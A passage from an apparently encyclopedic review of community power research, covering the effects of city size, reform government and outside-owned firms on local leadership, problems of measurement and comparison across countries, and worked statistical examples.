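The gap shrinks to 24 points. With 55 communities, about half of them small, that would not be statistically significant, though a gap of 40 points would be.

Accurate census data can also come from the wrong period. Gilbert's income figures are for 1950 and 1960, so for a town studied in the 1920s they describe the next generation, perhaps after the main employer had closed. A coder can reduce this problem by using the census nearest to the fieldwork, though censuses did not always include the same questions.

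### Parties, suburbs and outside ties

Walton found that power was less concentrated in communities with competing political parties, outside-owned firms or adequate economic resources, and in satellites of larger cities. City size and economic diversity made little difference.

*The Vertical Axis of Community Organization and the Structure of Power* (1967) connected this pattern with a community's ties to outside organisations. Such ties are "vertical", unlike the "horizontal" ties between, say, a local bank and a local hospital. Vertical ties can give people in a town resources that the established leaders do not control. For example, a county party chairman who can call on the state party for money and speakers doesn't depend on the goodwill of the town's biggest landowner.

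This is a plausible mechanism, but the result for party competition may be partly circular. If a study describes two parties that regularly defeat each other, the coder has good reason to record both party competition and a factional power structure. The two variables would then be related because they came from the same passage. A researcher could avoid this by measuring party competition from election returns, which exist whether or not the original study discussed parties.

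Case studies also omit information, which reduces the number that can be compared. If all 55 communities have usable information and divide into two equal groups, the groups must differ by about 26 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. If only 30 studies cover party competition, the difference must be about 36 points. Walton found no effect of city size, but with so few cases this is weak evidence that size has none.

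The result for satellites seems to conflict with what Aiken and Alford expected. They thought that a young, small, middle-class residential suburb would have the fewest centres of power. Its residents are fairly well off and have little reason to organise, and there is no industry for residents of its neighbourhoods to quarrel with. Groups concerned with the whole urban area concentrate on the central city. They expected an old, large, industrial central city to have the most, for the opposite reasons.

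Both could be right, because a suburb may have few organised groups and still have no ruling group. A coder using Walton's four types would call such a suburb amorphous and place it far from the pyramidal end. A formula that counts actors could give a very different answer. Under the dispersal formula for the fifty-one cities, Millport had four actors over four issues and scored 1.0, although the mayor and the bank took part in everything. A suburb where a different body handles each of the four issues alone would also score 1.0. Researchers need to know which kind of measure produced the findings about suburbs before comparing them.

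The effect of growth is even harder to assess. Aiken and Alford argued that when many residents move in and out, organisations lose the people who know how to deal with other groups. By their reasoning, a fast-growing city might have many centres of power but weak relations between them. They did not test growth separately because they thought a city's age and size already captured almost all the effect of population stability. Among their 676 cities, older ones had grown more slowly in the 1950s (a correlation of 0.48). A researcher would need to compare old cities that were still growing with young ones that had stopped to separate the effects of age and growth.

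Gilbert's pool covers enough years to look for changes in community politics, but research changed during those years too. If descriptions of dispersed power become more common after the mid-1950s, cities may have changed, or political scientists may have entered the field with methods that pick out different people. Repeat studies of the same city by the same method would be much better evidence of political change.

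### City size and form of government

Clark's survey linked dispersed decision-making with larger populations, and centralised decision-making with reform government. In *Community structure and leadership structure* (1972), a University of Houston thesis, Larry Lyon partially repeated Clark's analysis and another by Michael Grimes, Charles Bonjean and Robert Lineberry. Lyon used 39 communities and the same statistical procedures as the original studies.

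The main findings of both earlier studies held up. Larger communities had significantly more dispersed leadership. Even so, Lyon concluded that demographic traits were not efficient predictors of leadership structure and had perhaps been overemphasized.

These conclusions are compatible. In a sample of 39, a simple correlation reaches significance at about 0.32. A correlation of 0.35 between size and dispersal would be significant but would account for only 12 per cent of the variation between communities. A researcher could be fairly confident that size was related to dispersal and still guess poorly how dispersed power was in any particular city.

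The best predictor was Lineberry and Edmund Fowler's index of reform institutions. Lyon found that the more reformed a community was, the less dispersed its leadership tended to be. Lineberry and Fowler reported in 1967 that reformed cities also taxed and spent less, which fits Clark's link between centralised decisions and smaller budgets.

Aiken and Alford suggested why unreformed government might help disperse power. A large council gives outside groups more members to approach, and a member elected by a ward has reason to carry that neighbourhood's demands to other groups. Organisations can use party labels to identify candidates who might become allies, and the party can also bring those organisations together.

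But causation may also run the other way. Aiken and Alford thought that organised groups probably shape political institutions as well as benefiting from them. Strong unions and ethnic associations may defeat a proposal to abolish wards because they would lose seats. The city's unreformed government would then be partly a result of dispersed power. Measuring leadership before and after cities changed their charters would help separate the two effects, especially if the state had imposed the change.

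Reform government is also tied up with other traits. Among Aiken and Alford's 676 cities, older ones tended to have these features:

| Feature of government | Correlation with a city's age |
|---|---|
| More council members | 0.41 |
| Mayor and council instead of a city manager | 0.27 |
| Elections with party labels | 0.24 |
| Council members elected by wards | 0.16 |

Age in turn correlated at 0.54 with size. Because of such overlaps, a trait can look unimportant in a regression even if it matters. For example, let size correlate at 0.35 with dispersal, reform at −0.45 with dispersal, and size at −0.30 with reform. Holding reform constant, the correlation between size and dispersal is

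(0.35 − 0.135) / √((1 − 0.2025) × (1 − 0.09)) = 0.25

With 39 communities, 0.35 is statistically significant but 0.25 is not. A researcher who reported only the regression might conclude that size had no effect. But if larger cities resist reform and therefore keep more independent groups, controlling for reform would remove part of the real effect of size.

Lyon's replication is useful but not fully independent. Grimes, who co-wrote one of the studies under review, sat on the thesis committee. Reusing the original procedures was a sensible way to check whether the results were a fluke, but it would also repeat any fault in those procedures, including any bias from counting parties as participants in elections.

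Different measures may also explain why Clark and Lyon found a relationship with size and Walton did not. A larger city has more organisations, so informants can name more participants even if the mayor decides everything. Dispersal measured by counting participants should therefore rise almost automatically with city size. Coders who classify a whole city as pyramidal or factional are less likely to be swayed by the number of names. Researchers could test this explanation directly by counting only the actors whose views prevailed and seeing whether larger cities still had more of them.

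### Leadership structure as several dimensions

*Community Structure and Leadership Arrangements* (1976), by Grimes, Bonjean, Lyon and Lineberry, is the main later analysis. It relates community traits to several dimensions of leadership, dropping the assumption that leadership varies only from centralised to dispersed.

Bonjean and David Olson had already proposed four dimensions in 1964:

- Legitimacy: how many of the leaders hold public office.
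- Visibility: whether the wider community knows who the leaders are.
- Scope: how many kinds of issue each leader influences.
- Cohesiveness: how closely the leaders work together.

A small town could have leaders who hold no office but are known to everyone. In a large city, leaders might each specialise in one issue but meet every week. Calling one place more centralised than the other would leave out most of the differences between them.

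A combined score can also weaken a real relationship. If city size correlates at 0.40 with specialisation and at zero with weak cohesion, and the two dimensions are unrelated, size will correlate with their average at only 0.40 / √2, or 0.28. That correlation is barely significant with 51 cities and would not be significant with 39. If size affected the two dimensions equally but in opposite directions, its correlation with the average would disappear.

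Small studies support treating visibility separately. They suggest that holding office may matter more than demographic traits for whether people know their leaders. Preston and colleagues studied two dissimilar Texas towns, and *Visible, Symbolic, and Concealed Leaders in a Kentucky County* describes leaders who held office. Three places are far too few to establish the pattern.

Separating the dimensions multiplies the number of tests. With four dimensions and ten community traits there are 40 possible relationships, and about two can be expected to be significant at the 5 per cent level even if none is real. It is better to decide in advance which traits are expected to affect which dimensions. For instance, the argument about vertical ties implies that outside organisations will reduce cohesiveness, but it gives little reason to expect them to change visibility.

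### Which cities researchers chose

Walton and Gilbert could pool only the places that someone had chosen to study. Researchers often pick a town because it is close to their university, or because they have heard something interesting about it. The second reason can make size and power appear related when they are not.

In a hypothetical set of 100 small towns, 30 are each run by a single group. Researchers hear about these towns and study 15 of them, but study only seven of the other 70. In the published literature, 15 of 22 small towns, or 68 per cent, will have concentrated power. If researchers choose large cities without regard to who runs them, and 30 per cent of those also have concentrated power, small towns will appear more than twice as likely to have it. Adding more studies selected in the same way will only make the false result more precise. Clark's finding about city size is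 less open to this bias because NORC had drawn the fifty-one cities from a probability sample.

Pooling also puts very different places into one category. In *Community or Communities?*, Clark objected that most writers in the field used a single idea of "community" for places with widely different functions, and proposed a typology based on those functions. If most large communities in a pool are central cities and most small ones are suburbs, an apparent effect of size may come from the difference between central cities and suburbs. To separate the two, researchers should check whether larger central cities have more dispersed power than smaller ones.

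The findings may also reflect the original researchers' methods. In Walton's pool, reputational studies tended to find concentrated power more often than decisional studies did. Clark and three colleagues replied in 1968 that the structure of the communities also mattered, so the researcher's discipline and method could not explain everything. An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose reputational researchers studied 30 one-party towns and ten two-party towns, while decisional researchers studied five one-party towns and ten two-party towns. If power is concentrated in 60 per cent of one-party towns and 20 per cent of two-party towns, both methods could be accurate and still produce different totals. Reputational studies would find concentrated power in 20 of 40 towns, or 50 per cent, and decisional studies in five of 15, or 33 per cent. But if the methods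 do affect the results, the same uneven choice of towns could make party competition appear to matter when it does not. The comparison also provides less information than 55 independent cases would, because several towns in one study usually share the same researcher and method.

As a partial check, a researcher could use Gilbert's records of research quality to repeat the analysis with only those studies that covered several issues and described their procedures well enough for others to follow. If the relationship between party competition and dispersed power disappeared, poor or uneven fieldwork would be a likely reason. But the smaller sample could also make a real relationship harder to detect, so the size of the relationship matters more than whether it remains statistically significant.

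### Many traits and few cities

Researchers can easily find more community traits than they have communities to test them on. If they run independent tests at the 5 per cent level on 20 traits that are unrelated to how power is distributed, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Putting the traits into one regression does not remove the problem. When none of them has any real relationship with power, the share of variation they appear to explain is, on average,

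number of traits / (number of communities − 1)

Ten useless traits would appear to explain 26 per cent of the variation in 39 communities and 20 per cent in 51 cities, but only 1.5 per cent in a sample of 676. Researchers who run a regression on a small sample should report adjusted figures, which allow for this, or test how well it predicts the results for cities they left out when fitting it.

Agreement between pools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same study of Atlanta or New Haven can be in each pool, and several secondary analyses may repeat its mistakes. The table gives most weight to findings that appeared in separate sets of cities. It marks a finding as not retested if it rests only on pooled case studies or on an untested argument.

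| Finding | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cities have more dispersed power | Clark and Lyon found it; Walton did not | Held up in two multi-city analyses, but may partly reflect counting more participants |
| Reform government goes with centralised power | Clark and Lyon | Held up, though the direction of causation is unclear |
| Demographic traits predict leadership structure well | Lyon's 39 communities | Did not hold up |
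| Economic diversity goes with dispersed power | Clark found it; Walton found little difference | Did not hold up consistently |
| Party competition goes with dispersed power | Walton's 55 communities | Not retested |
| Satellites of larger cities have less concentrated power | Walton's 55 communities | Not retested |
| Rapid growth weakens relations between centres of power | Aiken and Alford's argument | Not tested separately from age and size |

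## When managers of outside-owned companies leave local affairs

One explanation for Walton's finding that power was less concentrated in towns with outside-owned firms is that the firms' managers withdraw from local affairs. When a national corporation buys a local factory, a manager who expects to move on replaces an owner who has lived in the town for decades. The new managers stop serving on the council and leading the Chamber of Commerce, and other people take over. The town's economic and political leaders, who used to be largely the same people, become two separate groups. The sociologist Robert Schulze, who studied Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1950s and gave it the pseudonym "Cibola", called this a bifurcation of local power.

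### Why managers might stay out

A local owner's success depends partly on people in the town, but a branch manager's promotion depends on people at headquarters. The sociologist Roland Warren, whom Given and Mitchell quote, pointed out that someone who holds a post in the local unit of a larger organisation must follow expectations from outside the community.

Promotion also often means leaving town. A 1970s essay in The New York Review of Books that is highly critical of large corporations quotes a congressman who said IBM was constantly moving people around the country. When someone asked a paper company's manager whether heavy pumping might dry up Savannah's groundwater, he replied, "I don't know. I won't be here." If a fifth of managers leave each year, only about a quarter will still be in town after six years (0.8⁶ = 0.26), so few would have time to work their way up to the presidency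 of a civic organisation.

Companies may also discourage managers from taking sides. When Shell built a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, it advised employees to "be helpful but go slow" in civic activities, according to Time's *Company Towns, 1956* (1956).

Finally, headquarters makes the most important decisions. A research memo by the civil rights organisation SNCC (1964) noted that the local manager of the International Paper plant in Natchez, Mississippi, could not threaten to move the plant away. Local leaders therefore have less reason to include such managers in their plans.

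### Office-holding in Ypsilanti

Schulze divided the town's history from 1823 to 1954 into four periods. In each, he identified the largest manufacturers and financial firms, using employment, capital and assessed property value for the manufacturers. His "economic dominants" were mainly the top executives of these businesses, people who were directors or officers of at least two of them, and the largest property owners. He then counted how many had held public office. Clelland, who repeated much of the study in Lansing, gives the figures:

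| Period | Economic dominants | Held public office | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1860 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 1860–1900 | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| 1900–1940 | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| 1940–1954 | 31 | 7 | 23% |

Part of the fall in the share of dominants in office after 1900 comes from the longer list of dominants. Their number doubled, while the number in office fell by less than a third. Clelland checked for this in Lansing by keeping only about 20 top business leaders in each period. The share in office still fell, from 58 per cent in 1880–1900 to 14 per cent in 1900–1920.

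The last Ypsilanti period also lasted only 14 years. If Schulze counted only offices that people held during each period, the drop from 28 to 23 per cent may just reflect the shorter time.

For the 1950s, Schulze also asked the heads of voluntary associations to name the town's leaders. They named only two of the 17 current economic dominants. Of these reputed leaders, 94 per cent had held public office, compared with 60 per cent of the dominants from local firms and none of those from outside-owned firms. Most of the reputed leaders were middle-class businessmen and professionals. Schulze thought they struggled to solve the town's problems without the backing of the large companies.

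### Whether outside ownership caused the withdrawal

Local business leaders had mostly left public office before national corporations bought many of the town's firms, so outside ownership cannot explain the main fall in office-holding. Only two of the 43 dominants in 1900–1940 were officers of outside-owned companies. Even if neither held office, only 12 of the other 41 did, or 29 per cent, compared with 81 per cent of dominants in the previous period.

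Ownership may well have mattered after 1940, when 17 of the 31 dominants came from outside-owned companies. If none of the 17 held office, seven of the 14 local dominants did, or 50 per cent. Clelland suggested that the new managers had continued the local owners' habit of staying out. That explanation fits the small change in the overall rate, but not the gap between 60 per cent and zero in the 1950s.

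Where managers lived could explain some of that gap. The giant plant that opened during the Second World War was two miles outside the city limits, and managers could find better housing elsewhere. People who live outside a city usually cannot stand for its council, whoever owns the company they work for.

Lansing was about five times as large as Ypsilanti and had grown more steadily. Clelland's figures for its economic dominants separate public office from civic leadership:

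| Period | Held public office | Held public office or a leading civic post |
|---|---|---|
| 1859–1880 | 85% | 85% |
| 1880–1900 | 55% | About 60% |
| 1900–1920 | 18% | 74% |
| 1920–1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1940–1959 | 14% | 48% |

The civic posts include seats on the boards of the Chamber of Commerce, the main hospital and the Community Chest (a joint charity appeal). Clelland had few records of civic organisations from before 1900, so the figure for 1880–1900 is probably too low.

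Lansing's business leaders largely left politics around 1900 but continued to lead civic organisations. Most of the city's large industrial firms did not have outside owners until the 1940s. Clelland thought the growth of the car industry made local government less important to business leaders, who now sold to a national market and had larger companies to run. That is plausible for the years after 1900, but the share of business leaders in office had already fallen from 85 to 55 per cent before the Olds car plant began production in 1902.

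By the late 1950s, 25 per cent of local dominants in Lansing and 27 per cent of those from outside-owned firms had held public office. Outside ownership therefore does not inevitably produce a gap as large as the one in Ypsilanti.

### Fund drives and annexation disputes

In 1956 Roland Pellegrin and Charles Coates reported almost the opposite of Schulze's result. In Baton Rouge, Louisiana, which they called "Bigtown", executives of outside-owned corporations made up much of the leading group and largely controlled civic policy. According to Clelland, these executives took part more because nobody else was filling the role than by choice.

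Clelland thought the choice of issues explained much of the disagreement. Schulze had relied almost entirely on two controversial political issues, annexing land and revising the city charter. Pellegrin and Coates had looked at community projects and organisations, which a company can support without making many enemies.

The behaviour of one company, which Clelland calls "U.S. Motors", supports this explanation. It had plants in or around both Michigan cities and stayed neutral on annexation in both. A Lansing official said the company wanted the city to annex the areas around two of its plants but feared antagonising the people who lived there.

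U.S. Motors was much less cautious about a fund drive for Lansing's hospitals. Its general manager gave $750,000 on its behalf, and his support ensured that the drive included an osteopathic hospital that many of his employees used. A researcher who studied only this drive would have ranked him among the city's most powerful people, but one who studied only annexation would have concluded that the company had withdrawn from local affairs.

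Clelland's evidence leans towards popular projects. He let the reputed leaders choose which issues to describe, and half of their 26 accounts were about the hospital drive.

Paul Mott later reviewed research on outside-owned companies in *The structure of community power* (1970), a collection he edited with Michael Aiken. A review of this literature needs to record which issues each researcher studied. Otherwise, a count of findings for and against withdrawal could partly reflect whether the researchers studied political disputes or charity drives.

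### What rosters and studies of decisions miss

A list of large employers can greatly overstate how active their managers are in local affairs. In Ypsilanti in the 1950s, 15 of the 17 people on such a list were not among the reputed leaders.

A roster of only top executives can also understate how active their companies are. U.S. Motors had a committee that considered local requests for money and staff time, and another large Lansing manufacturer assigned two or three people to community organisations. The average number of economic dominants on the Chamber of Commerce board fell by about two-thirds, from 9.7 in the 1930s to 3.1 in the 1950s. When Clelland included other officials of their companies, the drop was just over a third, from 10.4 to 6.5. Researchers could see how much of the apparent withdrawal was delegation by matching organisations as well as individuals.

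Studies of local decisions have a different weakness, because officials may give a company what it wants before it asks. A Lansing councilman told Clelland that the council would do anything for three large manufacturers. He may have exaggerated, since an officer of one of them complained that the council had handled industrial zoning poorly.

Dahl's formula shows how a researcher could miss this kind of power. Suppose a council has a 0.9 chance of keeping a factory's property tax low, whether or not the manager asks. If the researcher studies the manager's request, the measured power, M, is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. But if the chance would be only 0.3 for a factory that could not move, the company's ability to leave makes a difference of 0.6.

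Companies differ in this ability. In *Who Rules America?*, Domhoff describes tension between corporations, which can move if taxes or wages seem too high, and local landowners and developers, whose property cannot. A researcher could compare how councils treat companies that can easily move with how they treat companies tied to a mine or harbour. This would be only a rough test, since mines differ from light factories in many other ways.

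The relevant decision may also be made outside the city. According to The New York Review of Books, the paper company Union Camp got the Georgia legislature to pass a law in 1950 creating industrial zones that Savannah could never annex. The essay estimates that the company underpaid local taxes by $3–4 million a year, about a third of the county's budget, though these are a critic's figures. Even a complete study of Savannah's council votes would have missed the law, because the state legislature passed it.

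Schulze believed that the large companies in Ypsilanti still had power but chose to use it only to veto proposals they disliked. It is hard to distinguish a company that chooses not to use its power from one that has lost it. If a company still has power, officials will probably avoid proposals they expect it to oppose. If it has lost its power, they will probably tax and regulate it much as they would any other business.

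In Lansing, economic dominants used a veto on only one of the eleven issues that Clelland studied, and that issue was minor. This result fits either possibility. Interviews about abandoned proposals would be more useful than a count of vetoes.

Researchers must also decide whose power they are measuring. The plant manager in Natchez could not threaten to close the plant, but someone at headquarters presumably could. A list of local residents would omit that person, and it would be a mistake to credit the manager with the threat instead.

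### Takeovers, headquarters and local giving

Later evidence is more about charity and civic leadership than public office. The New York Review of Books describes a study of Rochester, New York, in which corporate contributions fell after mergers, and outside-owned firms responded less to community needs than local firms did. The mergers may have caused the fall, but companies that were already struggling may have been both easier to buy and less generous.

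Researchers have disagreed about how outside-owned companies affect towns more widely. In 1946 C. Wright Mills compared three pairs of American cities and concluded that big business tended to lower civic welfare. Irving Fowler later studied 30 small cities in New York State and found that outside-owned corporations were, if anything, associated with higher welfare scores. Mills's comparison cannot separate the effect of ownership from that of firm size, because his "big-business" cities had large, outside-owned firms and his "small-business" cities had small, local ones.

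Heying (1997), in *Civic Elites and Corporate Delocalization*, used evidence from Atlanta and other cities to argue that business leaders became less engaged as corporate ownership became less tied to place. He was responding to the political scientist Robert Putnam, who had attributed the decline of American civic life largely to television and generational differences.

A researcher could compare these explanations by following cities that lost company headquarters and similar cities that kept them. Suppose executives held 40 per cent of civic board seats in both groups at the start, and 20 years later held 32 per cent in the cities that kept headquarters and 20 per cent in those that lost them. Television and generational change could explain the eight-point fall common to both groups, but probably not the other 12 points. The comparison would still be misleading if headquarters mainly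 left cities that were already in decline.

Brookings' *Corporate Citizenship and Urban Problem Solving* (2006) attributes the weakening of civic organisations led by chief executives to mergers, the loss of major local banks and declining manufacturing employment. In a related case study of Baltimore, Brookings (2006) found that staff of the business group GBC had partly filled the gap left by hometown bankers and utility executives. A 2016 journal article with the same title as the report cautions that writers widely accept that corporate civic leadership has declined, but have done relatively little empirical research on how much.

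Journalists have described a similar change in Atlanta. In *The business blueprint for the Atlanta we know today*, Saporta writes that about a dozen business leaders were behind most of the city's decisions in the 1960s. SaportaReport describes more recent business leaders as more transient and globally focused, and reports that charitable foundations now play a larger part. Several of these foundations are named after business figures, so a study that counted only current executives could miss the continuing influence of business wealth.

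The broadest evidence comes from *Golfing Alone?*, which covers 100 American cities from 1987 to 2002. The number of local nonprofits grew faster in cities with a higher density of corporations. The effect was especially strong for cultural and educational institutions that serve elites, and weaker for social welfare organisations. This suggests that losing corporations could affect opera companies more than food banks. But the number of nonprofits does not show who runs them, so testing Schulze's claim would require following the boards of particular organisations before and after local companies changed owners.

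## Using the same instrument in several countries

Most research on community power took place in the United States, where cities share a national constitution, two main parties and a tradition of private charity. Comparing countries can show whether business leaders have a large say in city affairs elsewhere too, or only under arrangements like these. But the same office, question or issue can mean different things under different laws and customs, which researchers call the problem of equivalence.

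A researcher who asked "the mayor" about influence in American, English and Dutch cities would be questioning people with very different jobs. In many American cities, voters elect a mayor who runs the administration. Most English cities have a mayor, but the post is usually ceremonial and the council leader holds executive power. In the Netherlands, the national government appoints mayors.

Issues are also hard to match across countries. Lansing's hospital fund drive was a major local project in the 1950s. The National Health Service had taken over most hospitals in England in 1948, so a researcher looking for a similar drive there might have found none and wrongly concluded that business leaders were inactive.

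### Three ways to make answers comparable

The simplest approach is to ask the same questions in every country, translated as closely as possible. Informants in different countries may still use the rating scale differently. To test for this, a researcher can ask everyone to rate the same invented person, such as a banker who persuaded the council to drop one tax but failed to stop two others. If American informants give this banker 4 out of 10 on average and Polish informants give 6, the same two-point gap between their ratings of real bankers may come from how they use the scale rather than from a difference in power.

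Another approach is to look for equivalent functions. For example, a researcher might interview the council leader in England and the mayor in the United States because both direct the city's executive. The weakness is that the researcher decides what counts as equivalent. To check that decision, the researcher can pick two plausible equivalents in each country, such as the council leader and the chief official, and see whether the conclusion is the same with either.

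The researcher can also let a panel of local informants say which offices and issues matter in their city. This avoids imposing foreign categories, but panels in different cities may apply different standards. A second, independent panel in the same city would show how much the answers depend on who was asked.

In the 1960s, Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune proposed a way to combine common and local questions. The researcher starts with a few indicators used in every country and checks that they correlate with each other within each country. The researcher then adds local indicators that correlate with the common ones in their own country. For example, civic activity might be indicated by voluntary work on a road in an Indian district and by turnout for a school bond vote in an American city. The method fails if the common indicators do not correlate with each other in every country. In a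 one-party state, for instance, high turnout may be a poor indicator of voluntary participation.

A Philippine study shows how hard it can be to interpret a borrowed question. In *The Search for Community Leadership in Morong, Rizal*, Angeles adapted a questionnaire that Schulze had helped to develop for Ypsilanti. In Morong, a town 45 kilometres from Manila, 276 residents named 270 leaders, 118 of them only once. Many residents could not think of any names at first. Angeles suggested that they might not know who the leaders were, or that they might be following a Filipino custom of approaching officials through a go-between, and so naming relatives, friends and neighbours whom they could easily reach.

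Nominations for general influence correlated at 0.44 with nominations of people who could help someone get a job. That fits the go-between explanation, but powerful people can help with jobs too. Asking whether the person could settle the matter alone would have helped distinguish go-betweens from powerful people.

The answers may also have been scattered for reasons unrelated to the Philippines. The Angeles study surveyed ordinary residents instead of well-informed judges, and in East Side, Texas, most of the leaders named by residents and activists were also mentioned only once.

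### Seattle, Bristol, Córdoba and Lima

Delbert Miller, who had studied Seattle, used the same reputational method in Bristol, an English city of similar size. As in Hunter's Atlanta study, judges picked the leading names, here called "top influentials", from lists of leaders in various fields. Miller then asked top influentials whom they would choose to lead a major community project. He called the people they chose most often "key influentials".

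In Miller's 1958 results, business leaders made up about a third of the top influentials in both cities. But they were eight of the 12 key influentials in Seattle and only three in Bristol. Miller concluded that business was the dominant influence in Seattle but not in Bristol, where the city council mattered more.

The conclusion therefore rests on the shorter lists, and on what people had in mind when they chose leaders for a project. If a project in Seattle needed private donations and one in Bristol needed council money, it made sense to choose more business leaders in Seattle. That would be a real difference in how the two cities got things done, but it would not show that Seattle's business leaders had more influence over the council's decisions.

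*International community power structures* (Miller, 1970) extended the comparison to Córdoba in Argentina and Lima in Peru. With only one city in each country, a researcher can't tell whether an unusual result comes from the city or the country. Lima is particularly hard to interpret because it is the national capital. Ministers, generals and the heads of national banks work there, and judges might name them even if they had little to do with city affairs. Adding another large Peruvian city would show how much of Lima's pattern came from being the capital.

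### Six cities near the United States–Mexico border

A team from Michigan State University studied several cities on each side of the border between the United States and Mexico. Erickson's 1961 thesis, *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*, compares San Diego, El Paso, Tucson and Las Cruces with Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana. William D'Antonio and William Form later wrote a book on El Paso and Juárez that also followed local issues.

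The researchers wanted informants from the main areas of community life but did not require them to hold the same posts in every city. In Tucson they questioned 21 people, including journalists, school officials, a union director, the county health officer and the secretary to the Catholic bishop. El Paso and Juárez already had lists of names from 1954–55, so a few good informants from that study checked whether the lists were still current. This saved work but made the method differ between cities.

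The informants' nominations produced lists of about 22 to 45 top influentials per city. The team interviewed 22 to 42 influentials in each city and asked them to choose the ten most influential people, adding names if they wished. The table covers everyone on the resulting lists. Its percentages for government posts are Erickson's counts divided by the number of influentials.

| City | Influentials | Managers, officials and proprietors | Government posts |
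|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 36 | 83% | 2 (6%) |
| El Paso | 62 | 61% | 7 (11%) |
| Tucson | 44 | 59% | 2 (5%) |
| Las Cruces | 49 | 45% | 2 (4%) |
| Ciudad Juárez | 86 | 59% | 9 (10%) |
| Tijuana | 62 | 69% | 9 (15%) |

Erickson had expected government to be more prominent among Mexican influentials, and each Mexican city did have more government posts on its list than any American city. But Juárez also had the longest list, and government posts made up about the same share of it as in El Paso, across the river. Only Tijuana had a noticeably higher share, and two more officials in El Paso would have brought that city's share close to Tijuana's.

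The column for managers, officials and proprietors shows what can happen when a researcher compares one city from each country. San Diego's share is 14 percentage points above Tijuana's, but Las Cruces's is 14 points below that of Juárez. One pair would suggest that managers matter more in the United States, and the other that they matter more in Mexico. The average is 62 per cent for the four American cities and 64 per cent for the two Mexican ones. (The two countries' census categories also differ somewhat, as Erickson acknowledged.)

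San Diego and Las Cruces differ by 38 points, nearly as much as the 42-point gap Miller found between the key influentials of Seattle and Bristol. Some of the 38-point difference must reflect size, since San Diego was far larger than Las Cruces, while Seattle and Bristol were similar in size. Still, a large gap between two cities is weak evidence of a difference between their countries.

The two Mexican cities differed sharply on religion. In Tijuana, 15 of the 22 influentials who answered said they had no religious affiliation, compared with four of 23 in Juárez. A researcher who had visited only one of these cities could easily have mistaken a local pattern for a national one.

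The contrast between ethnic groups within the American cities was more consistent. In El Paso, people with Spanish surnames made up 39 per cent of adults but only 4 per cent of the influentials interviewed. In Las Cruces, they made up 43 per cent of adults but only 15 per cent of the influentials interviewed. This could reflect real exclusion from power, panels that knew few leaders of Mexican descent, or quite possibly both.

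Erickson also provided a useful test of whether a question meant the same thing in both countries. Early in the interview, the team asked whom people would choose to decide on a major hospital project. If the question had a very different meaning in Mexico, the overlap between the people chosen and those with general influence should have been different there. In Juárez, seven of the 13 people named most often for the hospital were also among the most influential in general, and in Tijuana eight of 13 were. The American figures ranged from four of ten in Tucson to nine of ten in San Diego. The Mexican cities fell within this range, which suggests that the question had a similar meaning in both countries, although six cities are too few to detect a small difference.

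### Leaders' values in four countries

*Values and the Active Community* (1971) reports a much larger study from the 1960s, in which researchers in India, Poland, the United States and Yugoslavia examined whether local leaders' values affected social change and development in their communities. The archive record (Jacob and Teune, 2001, *Mednarodna raziskava o političnih vrednotah, 1966*) covers 30 communities in each of three of these countries, with samples of 947 leaders in India, 905 in the United States and 1,179 in Yugoslavia.

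The researchers chose American cities, Yugoslav communes and Indian "blocks" (administrative districts) as roughly equivalent units because each had similar power over various kinds of decision. Within each country, they selected both richer and poorer places and interviewed elected officials, appointed officials and leaders of organisations, mainly local political parties.

The three roles made the samples nominally comparable, but a party leader in one-party Yugoslavia had a different position from an American county chairman. The design was also positional, so it missed influential people who held no such post.

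The researchers measured what happened in each community with an index of "activeness", which Jacob and Teune describe as combining government initiatives with citizen participation. They had much more local detail on the American communities, with 58 variables in the data files, than on the Indian ones, with 30, or the Yugoslav ones, with 21. Activeness is different from dispersed power, because a strong ruling group can organise a busy programme of public works and bring out thousands of volunteers.

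The study included around 3,000 leaders, but the test of whether their values affected a community had only 30 communities per country. Within one country, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Combining the countries gives more cases but also introduces every other difference between them. The researchers chose the communities deliberately, not at random, so national averages need particular caution.

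The programme later grew to include over 13,000 leaders in more than 750 communities across 25 countries. *Democracy and Local Governance, 1966 and 1991* (Mlinar, 2024) combines data from two of its waves. The 1966 researchers interviewed leaders in person, but the record of the combined data lists self-completed questionnaires. As with the later mailings to Clark's cities, some of the apparent change between the waves could come from the switch in method.

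Teune's *Local Responses to Globalization in Patterns of Governance* reviews later work and reports a clear connection in the 1990s between a locality's global ties and its leaders' democratic values. Leaders in more globally connected places also involved more groups in local decisions. Such a connection could arise from national differences alone. If localities in Western countries averaged 8 out of 10 for both global ties and democratic values, and those in former communist countries averaged 3 for both, pooling all the localities would produce a strong correlation even if ties and values were unrelated within every country. The researcher should first calculate the correlation separately in each country and then check whether the results agree.

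### Surveys of mayors and councillors

Terry Clark's Fiscal Austerity and Urban Innovation project, which began in 1982, replaced interviews with mailed questionnaires. It surveyed mayors, council members and chief administrators in American cities of more than 25,000 people, and teams in more than thirty other countries adapted the questions. Officials reported what various groups wanted the city to spend, and how often the city had responded favourably. These answers come closer to measuring power than answers about officials' own values do. But a group can often get what it wants because others want it too, as the notables in Lawrence did.

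European researchers have run a separate series of surveys since the 1990s. Their first two surveys of mayors received 2,711 responses in 2002–04 and 2,623 in 2014–16. In the later survey, 592 responses came from Germany and five from Iceland, so a simple average of all the mayors would mostly reflect the countries with many respondents. The number of French mayors who responded fell from 188 to 69 between the two surveys, so a change in the French results could reflect who replied as well as what mayors thought.

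The latest completed wave, in 2023–24, was a survey of municipal councillors. It has more than 30,000 respondents and partners from 28 countries according to IFDT's *LocGov Research Network* (2026), or 29 countries according to Egner, Heinelt and colleagues (2024). The results fill two volumes, and *Municipal Councillors in Europe* (Navarro 2026) lists relations with mayors and administrators among their subjects. The network is preparing a third survey of mayors, in more than 40 countries.

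According to the European Urban Research Association (EURA), the earlier councillor survey covered only municipalities with more than 10,000 inhabitants, while the new one also includes smaller ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of councillors in larger municipalities and 80 per cent in smaller ones feel influential, and that neither figure has changed. If half of the new respondents come from smaller municipalities, the overall figure will rise from 60 to 70 per cent. To measure real change, researchers should compare results from the same countries and from municipalities of the same size.

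Other recent surveys have fewer answers or lower response rates:

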